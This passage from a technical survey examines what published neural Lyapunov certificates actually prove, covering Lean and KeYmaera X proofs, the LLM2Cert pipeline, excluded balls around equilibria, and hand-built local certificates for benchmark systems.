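The first term pulls the state towards the origin, and the second rotates it slowly around the x₃ axis. The pull vanishes only on a circle of radius ½ in the top face of the cube. V strictly decreases at every other nonzero state, because g is above 0.14 wherever the rotation could raise V. The circle lies in a facet, so V meets the theorem's conditions on the box [−2, 2]³, and the origin is the only equilibrium. But a trajectory that starts on the circle stays on it forever, so the theorem is false in three dimensions.

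Hyperlyve's certificates should not contain this error, because the program checks more than its theorem requires. Its linear programs work with closed polyhedra, which include their facets, so a successful run shows that ∇V·f is strictly negative on the facets too. D⁺V is then negative on every facet outside the excluded cube, and the argument about corners is unnecessary. In the example above, the program could not prove a negative bound next to the circle, so it would not certify V.

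For a ReLU-based V, the check should require ∇V·f < 0 on each closed polyhedron, except at the origin. This test assumes that f is continuous. If the controller switches abruptly at a facet, the state can slide along that facet with a mixture of the velocities on its two sides. The check must then combine each of the two gradients with each of the two velocities.

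## Proofs checked by a proof assistant

Some of the errors described so far, including the forgotten condition V(0) = 0 and the false theorem about facets, are in the step from the inequality to stability, which no solver checks. A proof assistant can check that step as well as the inequality. The user writes the claim as a theorem about real numbers in a formal language and supplies a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step of the proof. The theorem can cover every x ≠ 0, so it needs no excluded ball or tolerance.

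Such a proof can succeed at the equilibrium, where dReal fails, because it does not have to proceed box by box. For example, the earlier hand calculation for the pendulum shows that V changes at a rate of at most −‖x‖²(1 − 0.373‖x‖²), and the argument is the same at a distance of 1 from the equilibrium as at 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

*Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (Doll and Shames, 2026) explains how the proof assistant Lean checks proofs. Each statement is a type, a proof is a term of that type, and Lean's kernel confirms that the two match. Users usually generate these terms with programs called tactics. A faulty tactic cannot produce a false theorem because the kernel checks its output. However, Lean cannot check whether a definition expresses what its author meant, so a slightly wrong definition of "stable" may make a false claim about a machine provable.

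*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) uses the phrase "neural proofs" for trained networks that an SMT solver, rather than a proof assistant, has checked.

### Stability proofs in KeYmaera X

Tan and Platzer prove the stability statement itself, not just the inequalities that imply it. In differential dynamic logic, [x′ = f(x)] P means that P holds at every moment of the trajectory from x, for as long as the trajectory exists. Stability of the origin is then the formula

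∀ε > 0 ∃δ > 0 ∀x (‖x‖ < δ → [x′ = f(x)] ‖x‖ < ε).

Lyapunov's theorem can be derived from the axioms of the logic as two proof rules, one for stability and one for asymptotic stability. To use a rule, the user supplies a function V and proves the theorem's conditions on some ball around the origin. These conditions do not involve trajectories. If the vector field f and the function V are polynomials, the conditions are statements of real arithmetic, which an algorithm can decide exactly.

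Deriving the rules this way also exposes wrong ones. A remark in Hassan Khalil's 1992 textbook suggests a Lyapunov rule for the stability of a set that may be unbounded, but Tan and Platzer give a counterexample.

Their proofs in KeYmaera X can keep physical constants as symbols. For the linearised pendulum x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −ax₁ − bx₂, they use

V = ax₁²/2 + ((bx₁ + x₂)² + x₂²)/4,

which changes at the rate −(b/2)(ax₁² + x₂²). One proof establishes stability for every a > 0 and b ≥ 0, and another establishes asymptotic stability if b > 0. For a linearised inverted pendulum with the corrective torque k₁x₁ + k₂x₂, they prove asymptotic stability for every k₁ > a and k₂ > −b, so an engineer can retune the controller within those limits without a new proof.

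They also proved that a rigid body spinning with friction is stable about the axes with the largest and smallest moments of inertia. Their recheck of the 2020 paper by Ahmed, Peruffo and Abate covered seven examples, and the largest took substantial manual work on the arithmetic.

All these systems are polynomial. The logic can be extended to sines, but the pendulum proofs cover only the linear model. Tan and Platzer warn that the linear model's global stability does not carry over to a real pendulum. Doll and Shames also point out that KeYmaera X relies on Mathematica and SMT solvers for real arithmetic, and the user has to trust their answers.

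### A language model, four solvers and Lean

LLM2Cert, which Cao and colleagues published in October 2026, automates both the search for a certificate and the proof. It works as follows.

1. A language model, gpt-5.6-sol, reads the equations, the region and the task, and proposes a formula for the certificate. If the system has a control input, it also proposes a controller.
2. The program turns each premise of the relevant theorem into a condition on the original region, with nothing excluded or loosened.
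3. It evaluates the conditions at a few thousand sampled states. Any violation goes back to the language model, which proposes another formula.
4. A router sends each condition either to the SMT solvers that can handle it (Z3, cvc5, Yices or dReal), with a limit of 30 seconds, or straight to Lean. An unsat answer proves the condition, and a real counterexample rejects the candidate.
5. Conditions that end in δ-sat or a timeout go on to Lean. The language model writes the proof, but the theorem statement, the definitions and the candidate are locked. If the proof fails, the model receives the error, its location and the names of similar lemmas, and tries again, for up to six rounds or 900 seconds.
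6. The program accepts a proof only if it contains no placeholders and uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

The lock in step 5 prevents the model from weakening a hard condition to make it provable. The model's first proof failed for 26 conditions. It repaired 21 of these proofs with the messages from step 5, 17 with Lean's unedited error output, and one when told only that the proof had failed.

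The paper's worked example is a safety problem: trajectories that start near the origin must never reach an unsafe disc. The certificate is 1 − x₁² − x₂², and the hardest condition is that this function increases along trajectories on the unit circle, where it is zero. Z3 and Yices do not support the cos x₁ term in the dynamics. dReal needs a bounded region, but the region here is the whole plane. cvc5 timed out. The third attempt in Lean succeeded by showing that the function's rate of increase is at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 everywhere on the circle. The proof is short, but it does not test the method at an equilibrium, because the circle is well away from one.

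LLM2Cert verified 81 of its benchmark's 105 problems. Most of these are about safety or sets that trajectories never leave. Lyapunov functions appear in 38 problems, and it verified 29 of them: 21 of the 26 stability problems and 8 of the 12 region-of-attraction problems. Cao and colleagues then kept the 81 certificates unchanged and tried each kind of checker alone, with up to 900 seconds per condition.

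| Certificates | Number | Solvers alone | Lean alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial systems | 41 | 41 | 30 |
| Non-polynomial systems | 40 | 18 | 34 |
| All | 81 | 59 | 64 |
| Stability only | 21 | 13 | 15 |
| Region of attraction only | 8 | 6 | 6 |

Z3, cvc5 and Yices handle polynomial inequalities exactly, so unlike dReal they can confirm strict decrease up to the equilibrium. The solvers took an average of 1.7 seconds on the polynomial systems they verified, while Lean took more than eight minutes. Lean is most useful for sines, exponentials and similar functions, where it proved 21 of the 22 certificates that the solvers did not resolve. The comparison covers only certificates that the combined method had already verified, so it does not show how either checker would perform on other candidates.

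A failed run gives little information about the system. For 10 of the 24 unresolved problems, the run ended when a Lean call timed out or the overall time ran out, and for another 6, it never produced a readable candidate.

### What a reader still has to trust

Lean has usually not checked every condition of a certificate that LLM2Cert calls "verified". The 81 certificates have 296 conditions, and 253 of them rest on a solver's unsat answer that Lean does not replay. The same is true of 110 of the 134 conditions in the 29 Lyapunov certificates. Solvers are large programs and can contain errors, as neural network verifiers do. Lean proved every condition for 64 certificates, including 21 Lyapunov certificates, and a reader who wants to rely on the kernel alone can use those.

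A second assumption is that trajectories exist for all time and are unique. Cao and colleagues make it in their Lean proof that the conditions imply stability. A proof on paper can derive it from the Lipschitz premise for any trajectory that stays in a closed and bounded sublevel set. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, had no theorem on the global existence of solutions when Doll and Shames wrote in July 2026. They concluded that a gap-free Lean proof of stability for an equilibrium of a differential equation was not yet possible.

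As worded in the paper, the assumption is that the trajectory from every starting state exists for all time. This is false for System 3 of the benchmark, where the trajectory from (7, 7) reaches infinity in finite time. Anything follows from a false assumption, so a theorem that relies on it in that form proves nothing about System 3. Proving existence inside the sublevel set would fix this. Tan and Platzer's formula for stability avoids the problem because it refers only to times at which the trajectory exists.

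A proof assistant cannot confirm that the equations describe the plant. A theorem about a continuously updated controller in exact arithmetic does not cover the sampling delay, the rounding or the motor's coarse steps, even when the kernel has checked its proof. Those effects have to be included in the equations or covered by a separate bound.

### From short formulas to trained networks

The certificates that LLM2Cert proves are all short formulas, not trained networks, which is the method's main limit for neural Lyapunov functions. The proof in the worked example depends on a few inequalities specific to its formula. For a network with 400 tanh units, V has 400 tanh terms, its rate of change contains products of those terms with the dynamics, and the weights have no pattern that a short algebraic argument could use.

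A more promising approach is to prove once that a bounding algorithm is correct, then run it on the network. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) provides much of what this requires. It defines a network in Lean as a graph of operations that can be evaluated over real numbers, intervals or a bit-level model of 32-bit arithmetic. It proves that interval bounds computed through the graph contain the true output, and that automatic differentiation returns the true gradient where the operations are smooth. The decrease condition needs both results because it involves ∇V. Lean can also recheck bounds from an outside verifier such as α,β-CROWN.

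The experiments are at an early stage. On 30 problems about image classifiers, the checks in Lean verified 6, while an outside program found bounds good enough for 13. The Lean program ran in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which the kernel cannot verify, so those six results are the output of a program written in Lean and not theorems that the kernel has checked.

George and colleagues also describe a workflow for a neural controller and its Lyapunov function, based on the 2025 training method of Li and colleagues. They report that one stage of the search for violations took about 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with the bit-level arithmetic. They also give an upper bound of about 0.187 on the loss over a small box. Positive loss marks a possible violation, so this bound does not rule violations out. The paper presents no completed stability theorem for the network.

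Doll and Shames have proved in Lean a theorem close to the one such a proof would end with. They show that a set K is stable if there is a continuous V ≥ 0 that is zero exactly on K, never increases along trajectories and has a closed and bounded sublevel set {V ≤ c} for some c > 0. V need not be differentiable, and time may be continuous or discrete. Because K can be larger than a single point, the theorem could also support a practical-stability claim. If V decreases between the levels c₁ and c₂, then max(V − c₁, 0) meets the conditions on {V ≤ c₂}, with K = {V ≤ c₁}. Their own examples are much simpler, such as x′ = −rx. Other groups are also working on control theory in Lean. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), which is about system identification, lists two further libraries.

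As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof, checked by a proof assistant, that a trained neural Lyapunov function meets the strict conditions. Formally verifying bound propagation would not be enough, because bound propagation still fails at the origin. A complete proof would also have to formalise a local certificate and the joining condition. That part should be easier, since it compares numbers of ordinary size.

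For a very small network, exact arithmetic is enough to prove that V decreases. The octagonal V for the linearised pendulum is a network of eight ReLU units that divides the plane into eight wedges. Within a wedge, ∇V and the matrix A of the dynamics are constant, so the rate ∇V·Ax is linear in x. If the rate is negative along the wedge's two edges, it is negative at every nonzero state in the wedge. With the octagon's corners rounded to nearby fractions, checking sixteen signs, two per wedge, therefore proves strict decrease everywhere except at the origin. Networks used in practice have far more pieces, and with nonlinear dynamics the rate is no longer linear on each piece.

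## What published neural certificates establish

Most published neural certificates prove only practical stability, even where the papers claim more. A few prove convergence to the equilibrium. The table below compares the main methods on the four questions from the opening section.

FOSSIL 2.0 (*Fossil 2.0*, 2023) trains small networks as certificates of stability, safety and related properties, and can train a controller at the same time. Zou and others (2025) use reinforcement learning to find a formula for V. SynNLF, by Zhao and others (2025), learns a polynomial V. The table's settings for Zou's method and SynNLF come from Cao and colleagues, who took them from the papers and the released code.

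| Method | Claim | States checked | Left out around the equilibrium | Tolerance or margin | Verifier | Gap closed? | Property established |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Stability, region of attraction | Region outside a ball | Ball of radius √ε, set by the user | None | dReal | No | Practical stability |
| Zhou and colleagues | Region of attraction, unknown dynamics | Disc outside a ball | Radius 0.2 or 0.45 (oscillator), 0.4 (pendulum) | Rate below −β | dReal and samples | Assumed | Practical stability, if the sampling constants are right |
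| Wu and colleagues | ε-stability, discrete time | Box outside a smaller box | Half-width 0.1 | Drop of more than ζ per step | Mixed-integer solver | No | Practical stability, if K is small enough |
| *Fossil 2.0*, with dReal | Asymptotic stability or region of attraction | Domain outside a ball | Radius 0.01 or 0.1 | None | dReal, δ = 10⁻⁵ | No | Practical stability |
| *Fossil 2.0*, with Z3 | The same | Whole domain | Nothing, unless the user adds a ball | None | Z3 | No gap | Asymptotic stability |
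| LyZNet, by Liu and colleagues | Region of attraction | Shell of the neural V, and an ellipsoid | Nothing | Rate at most −ε in the shell | dReal | Yes | Asymptotic stability, region of attraction |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | Region of attraction | Part of a box with c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂ | {V ≤ c₁}, radius about 0.1 after rescaling | None | α,β-CROWN | No | Practical stability |
| Zou and others | Asymptotic stability | Box outside a ball | Radius 0.05 | V above 6 × 10⁻⁶, rate below −6 × 10⁻⁶ | dReal | No | Practical stability |
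| SynNLF | Stability | Domain, by sums of squares | No ball reported | Offset of 5 × 10⁻⁴ in the rate | MOSEK | No | Depends on an exact recheck |
| Liu, anchored networks | Region of attraction | Sublevel set outside a ball | Small ball | None | α,β-CROWN or dReal | Yes | Asymptotic stability, region of attraction |
| Hyperlyve, by Yarbrough and colleagues | Asymptotic stability on a whole polytope | Polytope outside a cube | Half-width 10⁻⁶ | None | Linear bounds with branch-and-bound | No | Practical stability |

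Each entry in the last column applies to trajectories that start in a suitable sublevel set inside the checked region. The results from α,β-CROWN and Hyperlyve also depend on rounding errors being too small to change a sign. Liu's planar example with anchored networks does not depend on this, because dReal also confirmed it.

It is harder to tell what some other methods prove. Dai and others (2021) add a tolerance to their mixed-integer check, and this limits how close to the equilibrium their result reaches. Yang and colleagues (2024) use α,β-CROWN to check a decay condition that would prove asymptotic stability if it held at every state of the region. But α,β-CROWN relies on bound propagation, which can hardly finish at the equilibrium, so a completed run has almost certainly left out a neighbourhood or allowed a small violation. Readers can check the verification script for that setting.

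The January 2026 certificates for switched systems also exclude a ball around the equilibrium. A single matrix P that defines a quadratic Lyapunov function for every mode would be enough to close this gap. A separate quadratic function for each mode would not, because switching between stable modes can make the system unstable.

### The defence of the excluded ball

In *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023) describe the theory behind FOSSIL and defend its exclusion of a ball around the origin. They write that removing a very small region there is common practice and does not affect sublevel sets outside it, and that ε-stability covers the resulting notion of stability. They add that the caveat does not apply when Z3 is the solver.

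The second point is correct in that, if V decreases outside the ball, trajectories still cannot leave a sublevel set that contains the ball. But Edwards and colleagues use a Lyapunov function to conclude that trajectories reach the equilibrium, possibly only in the limit, and a check that excludes the ball does not support that conclusion.

Their framework already includes a certificate that fits what dReal can prove. They call it "reach-and-stay while avoid". The user names a final set, and the solver confirms two conditions for some level β:

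1. V falls at a rate of at least γ > 0 along every relevant trajectory while V is above β.
2. V exceeds β on the boundary of the final set.

Trajectories then enter {V ≤ β} in finite time and stay in the final set from then on. Neither condition concerns the equilibrium, so dReal can check both without an excluded ball. FOSSIL finds β by a line search after verifying the other conditions. On five benchmarks of this kind, all ten runs succeeded, with average times from 0.7 to 27 seconds. A user who needs only practical stability can therefore request it directly and choose the size of the final set in advance.

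Sources disagree about the size of FOSSIL's excluded ball. Yarbrough and colleagues give its radius as about 10⁻⁴ and say that dReal's tolerance requires it. Cao and colleagues give 0.01 for the Lyapunov example in the FOSSIL 2.0 paper, and 0.01 or 0.1 for individual benchmarks. Both accounts could be true of different runs, because the user sets the radius as part of the domain. The Poly2 benchmark from the first version of FOSSIL excludes a ball of radius 0.01, even though it was verified with Z3, which does not need the exclusion.

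However, the tolerance does not explain a radius of 10⁻⁴. FOSSIL's released setting is δ = 10⁻⁵, which requires a radius of about 0.0045 if V falls at a rate of ‖x‖². A radius of 10⁻⁴ would require a δ below 5 × 10⁻⁹. The 10⁻⁴ radius may come from Yarbrough and colleagues' own runs, but 0.01 and 0.1 are the radii to use when judging the published certificates.

The comparison also puts FOSSIL at an unnecessary disadvantage. Yarbrough and colleagues ran it with dReal and square activations, which make V a polynomial. Several of their benchmarks have polynomial dynamics, so Z3 could have checked the same kind of V right up to the equilibrium, although it might have taken longer.

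### A large ball that is covered and a tiny one that is not

Yarbrough and colleagues also list LyZNet's excluded radius as about 10⁻² and present Hyperlyve's 10⁻⁶ as an advantage. They leave out LyZNet's local certificate. Liu and colleagues join the neural function to an ellipsoid on which they have already proved convergence, so their check covers every state in the certified set. The size of the region where the neural function fails therefore does not affect the conclusion.

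In the second system with a hidden circle, trajectories settle on a circle of radius 5 × 10⁻⁷ instead of at the origin. Outside radius 10⁻⁶, the system pulls inwards at a rate of at least 0.6. If V has regular octagons as its sublevel sets, their corners reduce this rate by at most tan 22.5° ≈ 0.41, so V falls at a rate of at least 0.18V. The dynamics are smooth and the origin is the only equilibrium, as Hyperlyve's theorems assume. A perfectly accurate run would therefore accept V and falsely report asymptotic stability.

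LyZNet would reject the system at its first step. The linearisation at the origin has eigenvalues 1 ± i, and with Q = I the Lyapunov equation gives P = −½I, which is not positive definite. LyZNet therefore has no ellipsoid to start from, no matter how far from the origin the neural function decreases.

This example also contradicts one of Hyperlyve's theorems as printed. Yarbrough and colleagues call their algorithm "sound and complete", and their proof assumes that the decrease test covers every state except the origin. But the algorithm reports a violation only at states where some coordinate has magnitude at least h, which they set to 10⁻⁶, so the proof does not apply to the test the program runs.

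The word "exact" is accurate in a narrower sense. Some earlier methods replace f with a piecewise-linear approximation before checking V. Hyperlyve bounds the true nonlinear f on each polyhedron, so its result needs no correction for such an approximation. The program also has a second small gap, which the theorem does not account for. While listing the polyhedra, it discards any whose largest inscribed ball has a radius below a tolerance, so it never checks V on very thin polyhedra.

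The floating-point tolerances that Yarbrough and colleagues cite are a reason to exclude the neighbourhood of the equilibrium from a direct check. A local certificate could still cover that neighbourhood, so the tolerances don't justify leaving it unverified.

Hyperlyve still has the advantage of speed. It verified a ten-node epidemic model in 77 seconds, while LyZNet reached its one-hour limit with four nodes. On the inverted pendulum with a neural controller, Hyperlyve took 11 seconds and LyZNet took 318. The two could be used together, with Hyperlyve checking the large region and a local ellipsoid covering the cube.

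LyZNet is better suited to finding most of a region of attraction. For a model of two connected power generators, Liu and colleagues used it to verify 82% of the true region, while a sixth-degree sum-of-squares function reached 19%. For the Van der Pol oscillator, they tested two values of a parameter that makes the equations stiffer. Both methods covered about 94% of the region at the lower value, but at the higher value LyZNet covered 85% and the sum-of-squares function 71%. When Liu and colleagues tried FOSSIL 2.0 on the oscillator, it verified a smaller region than a plain quadratic function did.

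### Five tools under strict conditions

Cao and colleagues tested how many certificates still pass verification without an excluded ball or added tolerance. They ran five existing tools on the systems in their benchmark that each tool supports, with a limit of 40 minutes per system. They counted the systems that each tool verified under its own conditions, then rechecked those certificates under the strict conditions, using the same kind of solver as the tool. The last column gives LLM2Cert's results on the same systems.

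| Tool | Systems supported | Verified on its own terms | Accepted under strict conditions | Verified by LLM2Cert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial synthesis with Z3 | 8 | 0 | – | 8 |
| FOSSIL 2.0 | 49 | 8 | 5 | 38 |
| Neural barrier functions with bound propagation | 8 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Reinforcement learning (Zou and others) | 7 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| SynNLF | 8 | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| At least one of the five | 51 | 19 | 11 | 40 |

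The five tools' counts add up to 20 systems verified and 12 with surviving certificates, instead of 19 and 11, so two tools must have verified the same system, and both of their certificates survived. LLM2Cert verified 17 of the 19 systems and another 23 that none of the five tools could verify.

The recheck used new runs of the tools, so it did not test the certificates printed in the tools' own papers. It covers safety problems as well as stability. A barrier function proves that trajectories never reach an unsafe set, and the condition on its rate of change applies only where the function is zero. That boundary normally lies away from the equilibrium, so the margin need not vanish and there is no reason to exclude a ball around the equilibrium. This is probably why all four barrier functions from bound propagation passed the recheck.

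Eight certificates did not survive. For four of them, three from FOSSIL and one from Zou's method, dReal returned δ-sat, which leaves them undecided.

For a Lyapunov certificate such as Zou's, the choice of δ could not have changed the result of the recheck. Strict conditions put the origin back into the checked set, where dReal returns δ-sat for every δ. The recheck may still have used a coarser tolerance than the original tools. Cao and colleagues ran dReal with δ = 10⁻³ in their own experiments and state no other value for the recheck, while FOSSIL's released setting is a hundred times finer and Zou's is finer still.

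For a safety certificate, the value of δ can change dReal's result. If the smallest margin on the boundary is 10⁻⁴, dReal must return unsat with δ = 10⁻⁵ but may return δ-sat with δ = 10⁻³. The paper does not break down FOSSIL's three failures by task, so the coarser tolerance could explain some of them. A second run with δ = 10⁻⁵ would show whether it does.

The recheck also gave LLM2Cert an advantage over the older tools. Eight conditions among LLM2Cert's 81 verified certificates also ended in δ-sat, but Lean then proved all eight. Lean was not tried on the older tools' four undecided certificates. The eight conditions show that a true condition can easily end in δ-sat, but they are weak evidence of how often δ-sat hides a real violation, because they come only from certificates that were eventually verified.

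The other four failures are SynNLF's and come from its offset of 5 × 10⁻⁴. If the offset is a constant, it must loosen the condition, because no V can fall at a positive rate at the equilibrium. A V that normally falls at a rate of ‖x‖² could then pass even if it increases within about 0.02 of the origin. The strict recheck removes the offset, which can expose a V that really does increase but can also leave the solver no room for rounding error.

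A failed sum-of-squares check also does not refute a certificate, because some nonnegative polynomials, such as Motzkin's x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, are not sums of squares. Cao and colleagues say they treat such inconclusive numerical results as undecided, and they report no state at which any of the eight certificates violates the strict conditions. Where both V and the dynamics are polynomial, Z3 could search for such a state or prove that none exists.

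The fall from 19 systems to 11 therefore means that eight systems lack proofs. It supports the criticism that the tools had not proved what a strict reading of "Lyapunov function" requires, but it does not show that those systems are unstable or that their functions are wrong.

### Which gaps a local certificate would close

For many of the published benchmarks, a short hand calculation covers the excluded region, where the tool's certificate does not apply. Each function in the table below strictly decreases along trajectories at every nonzero state of a sublevel set that contains the excluded region. The last column gives the radius of a ball that fits inside such a sublevel set. The tool's certificate shows that trajectories reach the excluded region, and the function shows that they then converge to the equilibrium.

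| System | Left out | Function that covers it | Radius covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator (Zhou and colleagues) | 0.2 or 0.45 | 1.5x₁² − x₁x₂ + x₂² | 1.1 |
| Pendulum with a neural controller (Zhou and colleagues) | 0.4 | 10θ² + (ω + 4.42θ)² | 1.8 |
| x₁′ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, x₂′ = −x₂ (FOSSIL, Hyperlyve) | 0.01 or 10⁻⁶ | x₁² + x₂² | 2.5 |
| x₁′ = −x₁³ − x₂², x₂′ = x₁x₂ − x₂³ (FOSSIL) | 0.1 | x₁² + x₂² | Any |
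| x₁′ = −x₁ − 1.5x₁²x₂³, x₂′ = −x₂³ + 0.5x₁³x₂² (FOSSIL) | 0.1 | x₁² + 3x₂² | Any |
| Six-dimensional polynomial system (Zou and others) | 0.05 | ‖x‖² | 1 |
| Lorenz system with ρ = ½ (Hyperlyve) | 10⁻⁶ | x₁²/10 + x₂² + x₃² | Any |

The pendulum is the least obvious case. Its controller applies the torque 20 tanh(−23.3θ − 5.27ω), which reaches its limit well inside the excluded ball, so the linearisation describes only a small part of what has to be covered. Let z = ω + 4.42θ, the combination of angle and velocity to which the controller reacts. The closed loop becomes

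θ′ = z − 4.42θ,  z′ = 19.6 sin θ − 7.7θ + 1.75z − 533 tanh(5.27z).

For |z| ≤ 10, the last term pushes z towards zero at a rate of at least 53|z|. With V = 10θ² + z², half the rate of change of V is then at most −44θ² + 22|θz| − 51z², which is negative at every nonzero state. The sublevel set V ≤ 100 lies in this strip and contains a ball of radius 1.8. Zhou and colleagues assumed that a local certificate existed, and for these equations one does. This calculation does not repair their covering step, and it requires knowing the equations.

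In the fourth and fifth systems of the table, the linearisation has a zero eigenvalue, so the standard recipe stops at its second step. Quadratic functions still work because the higher-order terms cancel. For the fifth system, the rate of change of x₁² + 3x₂² is

2x₁(−x₁ − 1.5x₁²x₂³) + 6x₂(−x₂³ + 0.5x₁³x₂²) = −2x₁² − 6x₂⁴.

A user whose system fails the eigenvalue test should therefore try a few simple quadratics before turning to anchored networks.

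Finding a neural certificate for a benchmark such as the Lorenz system tests the software, but it does not show that the system needed one. The three-term quadratic in the table already proves global asymptotic stability, since it changes at the rate −2x₁² + 3x₁x₂ − 2x₂² − (16/3)x₃², which is negative at every nonzero state. In the experiments of Yarbrough and colleagues, FOSSIL timed out on this system after an hour, LyZNet took 251 seconds, and Hyperlyve took 43 seconds with a network that has 10,868 polyhedra.

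A linear Lyapunov function is enough to prove stability for Hyperlyve's epidemic models. With infection levels x, the model is x′ = −Dx + (I − diag(x))BAx, where D holds the recovery rates, B the infection rates and A the links between nodes. No entry of BAx is negative, so x′ is at most (BA − D)x in every coordinate. If all eigenvalues of BA − D have negative real parts, there is a vector v with positive entries for which every entry of vᵀ(BA − D) is negative. The function v·x is then positive and strictly decreasing at every nonzero state of the cube. For ten nodes, the proof requires checking the signs of twenty numbers, the entries of v and vᵀ(BA − D), and it excludes no neighbourhood of the origin.

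Hyperlyve's other two benchmarks, the inverted pendulum and the robot arm, have tanh controllers, so the closed loop is smooth. A local certificate would very probably cover a cube of half-width 10⁻⁶. It could fail to do so only if P were badly conditioned or the second derivatives of the closed loop were about 10⁵ or more. The user would first have to confirm that the controller returns exactly the equilibrium torque at the origin.

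A quadratic function should also cover a small ball around the equilibrium in Chang and colleagues' examples, as long as training has not made the linearised closed loop unstable. The dynamics in these examples are smooth, and training starts from a controller that stabilises the linearised system.

For Wu and colleagues' certificates, proof of stability depends on whether a local ellipsoid can contain the whole excluded box. This looks likely for the inverted pendulum, where the box is less than 1% as wide as the checked region. It is doubtful for the cart-pole, where the box is much larger relative to the region and a kink in a ReLU controller could pass through it.

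One of Zou's systems rules out a proof of convergence altogether:

x₁′ = −8x₁x₂² − 10x₂⁴,  x₂′ = −8x₂³ + 3x₂² − 8x₂,  x₃′ = −x₃.

Every state with x₂ = x₃ = 0 is an equilibrium, so a trajectory that starts on that line stays at its starting point. The origin can therefore be stable but not asymptotically stable, so Cao and colleagues require only stability. The strict margin in the table of methods cannot hold at the other equilibria, so any valid check of this system must have used a weaker condition.

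For the examples of Li and colleagues, a local ellipsoid has to contain the whole set {V ≤ c₁}. This is plausible when c₁ is just above the value of V at the origin and the closed loop is smooth there. It is much less likely for their six-dimensional quadrotor, because the verified shell is so thin that a local certificate would have to prove convergence from almost the entire claimed region. The neural function would then add almost nothing.
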